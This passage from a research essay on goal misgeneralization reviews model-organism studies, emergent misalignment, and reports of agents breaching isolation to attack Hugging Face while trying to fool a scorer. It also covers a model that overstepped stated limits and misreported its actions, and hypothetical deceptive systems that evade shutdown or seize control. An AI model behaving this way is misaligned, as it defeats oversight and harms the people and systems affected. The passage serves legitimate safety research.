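The habit carried over to unrelated questions. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after training with shuffled options. The researchers also asked it to help choose between two careers, honest work and killing people for money. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The model had no preference for the harmful option, but someone who saw only the version with killing as option A might have thought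 it did.

Retraining repaired some models better than others. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered on mathematics, while two of the three copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of the unrelated questions. A developer who checked only the mathematics scores could have missed their remaining preference for A.

The last section said that nobody seems to have varied model size on the same ambiguous task, but Mishra and colleagues did so in a small study. Within the Qwen family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters mostly resisted the shortcut. This may be because a model that already solves most of the problems has little to gain from a shortcut, though the same should also have been true of Llama 3.1-8B, which could reach 82% and still collapsed. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible. They tested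 only one very strong shortcut, and their largest model is small by frontier standards.

### Training that chooses between Alice and Bob

In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, chance and inductive bias determined whether a model learned the shortcut. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) instead built the competing policies into a model and observed which ones reinforcement learning selected. They call the resulting models model organisms, meaning systems that researchers alter to show a failure so that they can study it.

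Their starting point is an idealized model that behaves like a mixture of N fixed policies. Given a prompt x, it produces the response y with probability

π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

where wᵢ is the weight of policy i and the weights add up to one. Each weight depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ through wᵢ = e^ηᵢ / Σⱼ e^ηⱼ. Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks, and let R = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ be the average reward of the whole mixture. Training that climbs the slope of R changes each η at the rate

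dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

A policy's η rises when the policy earns more than the mixture's average reward, R, and falls when it earns less. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one eventually shrinks to zero. If policies i and j both earn the highest reward, r*, then ηᵢ − ηⱼ changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R). This is positive if i has more weight, so whichever policy started ahead extends its lead. The lead grows more slowly as R approaches r*.

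This gives underspecification a precise form. When two policies earn the same reward, training exaggerates any initial difference between them. The calculation does not depend on what the policies would do elsewhere.

Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on multiple-choice science questions with answers they wrote for two characters, Alice and Bob. Each prompt began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, Bob does the reverse, and both begin by giving their names. The researchers paired each of 375 questions with both labels and both characters to make 1,500 examples. After training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

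They then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used. The model soon answered almost every question as Alice. Averaged over five random seeds, its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Under label B it fell from 0.40 to 0, although the questions were identical. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model came to answer mainly as Bob, and its accuracy under label A fell sharply.

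Accuracy under label A did not rise in proportion to Alice's share of the answers, which doubled. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to measuring accuracy by always taking the model's most likely output, which exaggerates small initial differences between Alice and Bob. In preliminary runs that sampled outputs at random, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

The effect did not depend on this one model or on refusals. Accuracy on the untrained label also fell to zero in models from the Qwen and Llama families and in a Gemma model 27 times larger. It fell to zero when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. The pattern was similar when the characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, but not as consistent. After training on one label, the model usually refused under the other but occasionally answered correctly.

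A larger version used six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer and three to refuse. Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on labels A, D and F. The policy that answered exactly those three became dominant, accuracy on them rose to about 60%, and accuracy on B, C and E fell to zero. They had in mind a deceptive model that uses training to learn more precisely which tasks are used in training, and so becomes more confident about misbehaving on the rest.

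Another version tested the proposed remedy of continually retraining a deployed model on its most recent tasks. The labels were now years, and each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year and refused later ones. The researchers built the mixture mainly from the 2024 policy, then trained on questions labelled 2025, then 2026.

| After | Dominant policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 |
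|---|---|---|---|
| Building the mixture | Cutoff 2024 | 78% | 0 |
| Training on 2025 | Cutoff 2025 | 81% | 0 |
| Training on 2026 | Cutoff 2026 | 96% | 0 |

Each round of training fixed the year it covered and left the model refusing questions from the future. The researchers compare this to whack-a-mole.

The researchers supplied the bad policies themselves, which limits what these results show. No policy in the last experiment answered questions labelled 2027, and none in the main one answered under both labels, so a mixture that only changes the weights on its policies could not have started doing either. The experiments do provide evidence that a real network can behave like such a mixture. Reinforcement learning could have taught the model to answer every question regardless of its label, which would have earned just as much reward, but it didn't.

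The second stage of training passes the reward test, but the stage before it taught the model to refuse. The experiment clearly passes the skills test because the questions were the same under both labels. It does less well on the goal test because refusing to answer isn't a skilled pursuit of anything. One variant does better on that test. Its unhelpful response was the letter after the correct one, so the model had to know the correct answer to produce it.

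Barzdukas and colleagues stress that the set-up is artificial and don't claim that natural failures work by the same mechanism. They made the models, the labels and the characters' names more realistic one at a time, but found it hard to do all of this at once. They offer their models as proof that a model can do well in training yet behave badly in structured ways elsewhere, and as practice material for researchers who want to predict when this will happen.

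### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly more widely. The standard example comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026 after a preprint in 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or praising Nazi ideas, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

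Training on secure code did not make the model misaligned on other questions, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the intent that the examples imply as well as to their content. In a further experiment, they trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666, but the researchers removed the instruction from the training data. GPT-4o still became misaligned on other questions, especially when their format resembled the number task.

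A base model, which has learned only to predict text, also became misaligned after training on insecure code, so the effect doesn't require the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping the training early would be a simple remedy, but early stopping avoided the problem in most of Schreiber and Goldstein's affected runs.

Emergent misalignment fails the reward test because the training examples were harmful. It mostly passes the skills test, though the insecure-code models did worse on a test of truthfulness. On the goal test, Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization for that reason. The related-work section of *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, groups both under unintended misgeneralization.

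Grouping emergent misalignment with goal misgeneralization makes sense if the question is what training leaves undetermined. "Write insecure code when asked for code" and "be a malicious assistant" both fit 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model learned something closer to the second, just as the CoinRun agent learned more than its examples required. But the difference matters to a developer, because removing the harmful examples would prevent emergent misalignment, while CoinRun had no harmful examples to remove.

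### Misalignment that needs a cue

The usual ways of reducing emergent misalignment can leave it in place in situations that ordinary tests don't cover, and this is its closest similarity to a latent goal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three remedies: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. They tested the models on the usual questions and then on versions containing a cue from the training data.

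In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Every recipe with fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. It also behaved well when someone who was bored on a road trip asked for suggestions, but when the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

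The table compares this with other experiments.

| Training | Model | Usual questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
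| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

In the experiments that mixed in chat, the cue was only an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. Training on ordinary chat afterwards worked best of the remedies in the table, leaving a rate of 0.41% with the same cue. This was about ten times the rate without the cue, but far below the rate after training on insecure code alone.

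Inoculation prompting had mixed results. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" attached to every example. The instruction is meant to account for the bad code, so that training changes the model's general character less. The trained models were misaligned under harmless instructions too, such as one telling them to be truth-seeking. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the training instruction afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the examples also reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

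*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) shows why these findings matter for commercial training. In the study, models learned to exploit flaws in the reward during the type of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products, and then misbehaved more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training on human preferences left one model misaligned only in some contexts, while inoculation prompting substantially reduced the misalignment. This case also fails the reward test, because the reward favored cheating. It is still more realistic than the insecure-code experiments, because nobody had to write the bad examples.

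### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit known security flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates frontier AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

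Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They worked out within hours what answer the test expected, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. So they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check.

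Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and that OpenAI believed they had no malicious intent. But METR later concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the scorer worked. On either account, they were trying to pass the test. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

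The incident passes the skills test easily. It is also the best candidate in this section for the goal test, because "get the scorer to award a pass" explains why the agents spent several days trying one approach after another and dividing up the work. None of the laboratory models showed anything like this. The CoinRun agent, for example, had one way of pursuing its proxy.

It is uncertain whether this case meets the reward test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model operating under reduced safeguards, and describes the model's actions as misaligned with the goals of its tasks. That doesn't settle what the model's training had rewarded. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information,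 and that the volume of material forced the investigators to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

The comparison with CoinRun looks weaker in light of *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (CyberScoop, 2026), which reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. The CoinRun agent behaved as intended until researchers moved the coin. If the OpenAI model was already breaking rules before the test, the test showed a known problem becoming more serious more than it revealed a hidden goal.

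### The Astra models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after testers explicitly told it that anything not on a list was off limits. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of bounds but went ahead because it thought the action was harmless or not expressly forbidden. AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards and warned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected the results.

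Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It would continue without asking permission, use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and give inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within bounds.

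This trade-off suggests how goal misgeneralization might arise in a commercial model. If a model rarely meets a limit during training, "finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" earn the same reward. The model could learn the simpler goal, and the difference would appear when it met an obstacle. But training that rewarded finishing too heavily would produce the same behaviour. OpenAI does not yet know which happened and plans to look for the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company intends to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour.

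In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Because this happened during training, it matters whether the agent would have earned reward for it.

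### Rival explanations

A misspecified reward is the most serious alternative to goal misgeneralization as an explanation for the frontier cases. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scorers rewards whatever the scorer accepts. If agents sometimes passed by cheating during training, then the reward reinforced satisfying the scorer, and the Hugging Face incident was reward hacking on a large scale. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists planned measures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment auditing, so the plans don't identify a single cause.

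A faulty set-up explains part of the Hugging Face incident. The agents had impossible tasks, weak isolation and test instructions to break into software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of models escaping their test environments. But these faults better explain how the agents were able to act as they did than why they chose to. An agent trying to do the task as set could have reported that it was impossible. The AISI results are harder to blame on the set-up, since some of those agents were explicitly told what was off limits.

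Imitation of human text is a strong rival explanation for emergent misalignment. A model's training text includes stories about villains, so examples of sabotage may lead it to behave like one. Dubiński and colleagues discuss this interpretation in terms of the personas a model can adopt. Imitation may also have contributed to the Hugging Face incident, because human writing contains many accounts of hackers who outwit a system and groups that organise to do so. Resemblance to these accounts is weak evidence of imitation by itself, since almost anything a language model does will resemble something people have written.

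Training records could help to separate these explanations. If imitation is responsible, the behaviour should appear before reinforcement learning begins. If the reward was misspecified, the records should show that cheating earned reward and became more common. If the set-up was faulty, the behaviour should largely disappear when the tasks are possible and the limits are clear. If the cause is goal misgeneralization, the model should have been rewarded only for honest passes, rarely or never cheated in training, and begun cheating when honest work and a passing score no longer coincided. No published evidence yet shows that history for a frontier model.

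## What would justify reasoning from small agents to far more capable systems?

Without such a training record, anyone who expects goal misgeneralization in a frontier model has to reason from other systems, most of them far smaller. Biomedical researchers have a similar problem. It would be wrong to give people a chemical to find out whether it causes cancer, so they give it to rats. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when such reasoning is sound.

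### Two uses of an animal model

*Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1995) distinguishes models that suggest hypotheses from models that support causal conclusions. The biologist Élie Metchnikoff developed his theory of how cells defend the body after watching digestion in the mobile cells of a starfish larva. Those cells work quite differently from human immune cells, but this didn't matter because he only needed an idea that he and others could test.

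A model that supports a causal conclusion has to meet a stricter standard, since researchers use it to infer what will happen in people without testing them. LaFollette and Shanks require that the animal and the human share causal properties, that those properties are causally connected to the effect in question, and that the two have no causally relevant differences. They doubt that animals usually meet the last condition. Pigs and people both dispose of phenol, for example, but pigs dispose of about 95% of it through a reaction that accounts for only 12% in people. Even between rats and mice, tests of whether a chemical causes cancer give the same result in only 70% of cases.

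LaFollette and Shanks argue that even if rats and people share most of the relevant machinery, the shared parts support inferences from rats to people only if they work independently of the parts that differ. The same objection applies to AI. A CoinRun agent and a frontier model are both neural networks that training pushes towards high reward, and the training of each is consistent with more than one goal. But the frontier model has also learned from a vast amount of human text. If that changes which goal the reward reinforces, the shared parts may not produce the same result.

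A good track record can mislead too. The philosopher Ronald Giere pointed out that all of the roughly thirty chemicals then known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks respond that in one set of tests, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that probably don't cause it in people. If both figures are right, a positive result in rats multiplies the odds that a chemical causes cancer in people by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which raises a 10% chance to about 10.5%.

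Small agents could be uninformative in the same way. If they learn proxies in nearly every ambiguous task, including tasks in which a larger model would learn the intended goal, then one more small agent with a proxy is hardly evidence about larger models. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to train small and large systems on the same ambiguous tasks and publish the cases where the systems learn different goals as well as the cases where they learn the same one. Mishra and colleagues made a start with their always-A experiment, in which the larger Qwen models mostly resisted a shortcut that smaller ones learned.

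### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel named this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains that researchers study a model because they can't learn enough about the target directly. But to know that the model is suitable, they seem to need detailed knowledge of how the target works, and with that knowledge they wouldn't need the model. One way out is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason why it shouldn't. Trott points out that extrapolation would then, oddly, be easiest to justify where people know least.

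The circularity is especially hard to avoid for AI systems that don't exist yet. To establish that a CoinRun agent is a good model of such a system, researchers would have to know how the future system's training will shape its goals, and then they would no longer need the CoinRun agent to find out.

Steel's answer is "comparative process tracing". Researchers first work out each step of the mechanism in the model, then compare the model with the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. If a difference at an earlier step would have to show up at a later one, they can check the later step alone.

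His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on food. It caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and people exposed to it had a higher risk of cancer, though that correlation might have had another cause. So were people more like rats or like mice? Researchers compared how the three species process the poison:

- In the first phase of metabolism, all three handled it similarly, and mice did so at a higher rate.
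- In the second phase, mice detoxified it extremely well, while rats and humans did not.
- In rats, the product then attached itself to DNA in liver cells, which went on to show unusually frequent mutations of one particular type. Human cells in a dish developed the same type.

The researchers concluded that the rat was the better model, although nobody had followed the whole process in a living person. The contrast is less clear than this suggests, since some experiments did produce cancer in infant mice. The method is still better than asking whether rats and people are alike in general.

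Steel's method has limits that matter for AI. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, explains what Steel's argument supports. If the mechanisms in the model don't push in opposite directions, and they operate without interruption in at least some members of the target population, then the cause raises the effect in that population. This gives no estimate of how often or how strongly. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, objects that the method requires a lot of knowledge about mechanisms, which are often hard to learn even in the model. Howick, Aronson and Glasziou, who write about evidence-based medicine, think that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of extrapolation but that nothing entirely solves it.

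### Four conclusions of different strength

Reiss also shows why better experiments on a model can't make up for an unreliable inference from the model to the target. Let q be the probability that a claim is true of the model, given the experiments, and let r be the reliability of the inference from model to target. The indirect route has a reliability of about q × r, so it is worth taking only if q × r is greater than p, the reliability of the best direct study of the target. If r is 0.85 and p is 0.7, q must be above about 0.82.

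For the clearest small-agent experiments, q is already close to 1. Two teams trained CoinRun agents with different methods and both saw them run past the coin. So nearly all the uncertainty is in r, and a further demonstration in another game would barely affect it. How large r is depends on what someone wants to conclude about frontier systems. Four conclusions are worth separating, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

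1. The failure can happen.
2. Its cause is general.
3. It happens at a given rate.
4. A particular future system has it.

CoinRun is enough to refute the idea that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) lists proof of principle among the functions of exploratory models, which can be valuable without closely representing any target. A developer therefore can't infer from a correct reward alone that a frontier model has learned the right goal, though something in frontier training might still prevent it from learning the wrong one.

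**Its cause is general.** This has moderate support. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in several kinds of commercial-grade system, and the always-A models show that a language model can learn a proxy from correct rewards. Biologists have reason to expect shared mechanisms in species with shared ancestry, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neural networks lack this connection to the humans and animals they sometimes stand in for. Small agents and frontier models have no common ancestor either, but they share a training method that adjusts a network towards whatever scores well. This is a good reason to expect that both can learn any goal that scores well, but it gives little reason to expect that both will learn the same one, as the unexplained clash between colour and shape in maze agents showed.

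The small experiments don't show how often goal misgeneralization happens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice. LaFollette and Shanks describe a related problem in animal research. Scientists who find that an animal can't develop the disease under study are unlikely to report it, so counting published successes overstates how well animal models work.

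Shah and colleagues propose that researchers list features that stayed fixed throughout a system's training, vary them at test, and count the fraction that lead to goal misgeneralization. No one seems to have published such a count for a frontier model yet. If a team varied 100 features chosen at random from the list and saw no failures, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3%. But if training had held 5,000 features fixed, a rate of 1% would still mean that 50 of them bring out a wrong goal.

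The harder requirement is that the choice be random. LaFollette and Shanks point out that if most of the thirty carcinogens that affect both rats and people belonged to one chemical family, the agreement between rats and people might hold only for that family. Similarly, testers would find it easiest to vary details such as wording, colours and file names. A low failure rate under those changes would be weak evidence about how the system would behave in a war or after a change in who controls it.

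Small experiments don't support the claim that a particular future system has goal misgeneralization. That would take a known rate for systems of that type, or evidence from the system itself. Small experiments can help find that evidence by showing what to look for. Reiss gives the example of vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical. Rats and mice exposed to it developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a very rare cancer, and doctors later found the same cancer in exposed people. Because the cancer is so rare, other causes could hardly explain the connection.

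Goal misgeneralization also has a fairly specific set of features. One is that modest training on cases where the proxy and the reward diverge often fixes it. A developer who found all of these features in a frontier model would have much better evidence of goal misgeneralization than one who had only seen the model misbehave.

### Where frontier training differs

According to Reiss, the International Agency for Research on Cancer can classify a chemical as "probably carcinogenic" despite inadequate human evidence if the animal evidence is sufficient and there is strong evidence that the same mechanism operates in humans. A similar case for AI would require checking, at each stage where frontier training differs from the training of small agents, whether the difference prevents goal misgeneralization, much as the second phase of metabolism in mice removes the poison before it does damage.

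The most obvious difference between the small agents and frontier models is that frontier models are pretrained on human text, which may make the intended goal easier to learn. Every maze and CoinRun agent started from random weights, so its first goals came from the reward and its inductive bias. But pretraining does not reliably prevent models from learning proxies, because the models that learned to answer A were also pretrained. It may also supply undesirable patterns, since emergent misalignment occurred even in a base model.

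Frontier models also train on a much broader range of tasks. This should remove many proxies, since a small share of unusual levels was sometimes enough to correct the small agents. But the effect on a given proxy depends on how many of those tasks distinguish it from the intended goal, and CoinRun's vast supply of levels showed that the total number of tasks is a poor guide to that.

Finally, frontier models go through several stages of training, while most of the small agents had one. Later stages might correct a goal learned earlier, but Brown and Young's agents usually kept their first preferences through a second stage. Training GPT-4o on ordinary chats after insecure code greatly reduced its misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

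None of these differences clearly blocks the mechanism, but each could make it much rarer. The comparison is also harder than it was for aflatoxin, where researchers could identify the product, the place on the DNA where it attached and the mutation that followed. Nobody has traced the corresponding steps from CoinRun's training levels to the "move right" policy. But unlike toxicologists, AI researchers with full access to a system can train many copies of it, remove a stage and see what changes.

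### Would a capable system notice the ambiguity and ask?

Another difference, which may matter most, is that the CoinRun agent had no concept of what people wanted, while a frontier model can describe what its developers want, often in detail, and can ask questions.

The optimistic argument is that goal misgeneralization is a problem of limited systems, which greater capability would solve. On this view, a capable system will understand that its training fits several goals and will recognise unusual situations in which those goals call for different actions. It will then ask, because asking takes little effort and a mistake could do serious harm. Alice's assistant would notice that, because of the pandemic, "book restaurants" and "arrange what Alice prefers" now called for different actions, and it would check with her before doing anything else.

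Shah and colleagues suggest building something like this deliberately. The system would keep track of all the policies that fit its training, for example by training a group of networks, and would defer to humans whenever the policies disagreed. They note that a system that acts only when every policy agrees may be too cautious to be useful, and that one that averages the policies depends heavily on the weight it first gave each one.

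The reply to the optimistic argument is that a system can know the intended goal without pursuing it. Developers can't tell from the ambiguous training data which goal the system has learned, but the system itself may not be uncertain. If an assistant has learned to get Alice into restaurants and finds out that she prefers video calls, it will conclude only that it has to persuade her. Asking people what they want would help only if the system already aimed to act on the answer.

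Several results fit this reply. The Cultural Transmission agent kept following its partner despite the penalties, some of the always-A models worked out the right answer but chose another, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions in simulations after reasoning that they were out of bounds. Asking questions is also a learned behavior that can misgeneralize, as it did when Gopher asked "What's 6?"

Greater knowledge could still help, however. Developers train frontier models to follow people's intentions in a huge variety of tasks, so a model might learn "do what the user means" as its goal. Its behaviour would then improve as it understood people better. The disagreement is about whether the learned goal refers to what people want or to some outcome that has usually accompanied it. Experiments on small agents can't help settle this, because those agents had no concept of what people want and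 could only learn outcomes.

If a system knows it is doing something unintended, developers can also look for that knowledge. Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures to come from models that deceive people, and such a model must represent, somewhere in its computation, that people did not intend its actions. They suggest using interpretability tools to find that knowledge, or training other models, perhaps with the same weights, to expose it. They warn that training against the tools could produce a model whose deception the tools can't detect.

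### The scheduler and the hacker

Shah and colleagues use two stories to connect their experiments to catastrophic risk. The first is about Alice's assistant, and they call it hypothetical. The second is about an AI programmer whose goal is to get people to click "merge", and they call it "necessarily speculative".

The story about the assistant stays close to the experiments. It involves a capable language model, a goal that depends on some fixed feature of the world, and a change in that feature. The harm in the story is a lie that could make Alice ill. Shah and colleagues get to a larger harm by adding that many powerful systems might depend on such features. A change in the world could then make a few of them fail, which would change the world further and cause more failures. The small experiments offer little evidence about this cascade, since each tested one agent alone. Tree Gridworld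 comes nearest, because the agent's own chopping created the scarcity that it couldn't handle.

The programmer's story requires much more of the model. Before it can pay its bribes, it has to learn about the world in general from the internet, and understand that it is a neural network whose overseers would shut it down if it did something catastrophic. It also has to run illicit copies of itself without them noticing. It empties the bank account of anyone who tries to stop it. In a more ambitious version, it waits until it has the technology to take over the world.

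Only the goal of getting clicks comes from goal misgeneralization. The rest of the story consists of assumptions about capability, access and oversight. If there were six such assumptions, each with an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be less than 2%. This figure isn't an estimate of the risk, because the assumptions are probably not independent and there are many other routes to a bad outcome. But it explains why Shah and colleagues expect that the story won't happen as written. They claim only that they know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

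In LaFollette and Shanks's terms, the small agents suggested a hypothesis, and the story describes what that hypothesis would mean for a powerful system. The story is useful because parts of it can be tested today. A coding model whose goal was clicks would sometimes choose a flattering description over a better program when the description was more likely to get its work accepted. The attack on Hugging Face has also made some of the story's assumptions less speculative. Nobody has confirmed the step that the small experiments were about, in which correct rewards produce the wrong goal.

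### The analogy with evolution

Many people worry about latent goals more because of human history than because of CoinRun. Natural selection gave our ancestors proxies for reproduction, such as a desire for sex, that worked while circumstances stayed roughly the same. Then people invented contraception, and many used their intelligence to satisfy the desire without having children.

The analogy with human evolution has a great advantage over the small experiments because humans are highly capable. They are also the only familiar case of a general intelligence produced by a blind optimising process. But LaFollette and Shanks would ask about causally relevant differences, and there are several. Evolution selected genes, which build a brain that then learns, while AI training adjusts the network directly. Evolution had no designer who could notice a bad proxy, create situations that exposed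 it and train against it. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have adopted it as a goal, whereas a frontier model has the concept of what its developers want.

Selective breeding is a rival analogy that suggests the opposite conclusion. Dog breeders selected for friendliness to people and got dogs that are generally friendly to people. They also produced flat-faced breeds that struggle to breathe, so even deliberate selection can have unwanted side effects. Breeding resembles AI training in that someone in charge checks the results, but the analogy is weaker in that dogs never became more capable than their breeders.

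Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's charge of unfalsifiability is strongest against the evolution analogy used alone. If a critic points out that today's models mostly behave well, a defender can answer that our ancestors also had plenty of children until contraception arrived. The answer is consistent, but a defender could give it however well the models behaved, so the analogy by itself doesn't specify any observation that would count against it. It also doesn't indicate which proxies an AI system will learn, or when they will diverge from the intended goal.

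The comparison with human evolution is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence. It suggests that a drive which training rewarded often will persist after it stops being useful, and Langosco and colleagues saw this when their agents kept collecting keys that opened nothing. This agreement between evolution and the small agents is weaker support for worries about frontier systems than some people who share those worries assume. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* lists "robustness reasoning", which relies on agreement among different models, as a strategy for extrapolating to humans. Such agreement is most valuable when the models have different weaknesses. Evolution and the small agents differ in most ways, since evolution produced great capability without any experimental control, while the small agents allowed precise control of very simple systems. But they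 have the same weakness on the point that matters most for frontier models, because neither our ancestors nor the CoinRun agent understood what their training was selecting for. Experiments on language models that can state the intended goal, and then have a chance to pursue something else, are better evidence on that point than more gridworld experiments would be.

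## Can any test reach options that no AI system has had?

Researchers can give a language model many chances to pursue something other than the intended goal, but they can't safely give it the most important one. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun to find out what their agent had learned. The equivalent test for a very capable system would be to give it a decisive option, such as a real opportunity to disable everyone who could correct it, and see what it did. Unlike in CoinRun, the experimenters could not start over if the system took the option.

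The CoinRun test was also easy to repeat, since researchers could count the failures, add varied levels and try again. The agent did not know it was being tested, but a capable system might, and it might have its own reasons for wanting to pass.

### Two models that training cannot separate

Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that show why that knowledge matters. A1 does its task as the designers intended. A2 has an undesired goal but, to avoid being shut down, behaves exactly like A1 throughout training.

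Suppose training scores a system with a function s that depends only on the system's outputs. If A1(x) = A2(x) for every training input x, then s(A1) = s(A2), however carefully the designers chose s. Inductive bias and chance therefore determine which of the two systems the developers get.

In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "move right" also called for the same actions until the coin moved. Varied training worked there because placing the coin randomly made the two goals call for different actions. It may not separate A1 from A2, because A2 also has a reason to behave well in any new training situation where developers would still notice and punish bad behaviour. The two differ only where A2 could act without anyone stopping it, and developers can't safely include that situation in training.

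The example assumes that the two systems behave identically in training. A real A2 would have to work out what its developers wanted in every training situation and never make a mistake. Shah and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce such a system, and experiments on the small agents can't provide an estimate because those agents had no concept of a developer. The example therefore shows that a perfect training record is compatible with a dangerous goal, but it gives no reason to think that the combination is common.

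### Safe and dangerous inputs

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, gives a more general account of the problem in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He divides the situations an AI could face into safe inputs, which developers can use for training and testing, and dangerous inputs. In a talk that September, he defined a dangerous input as one that gives the AI an option with a non-trivial probability of disempowering all of humanity. "Input" here means the AI's whole environment, including the options open to it.

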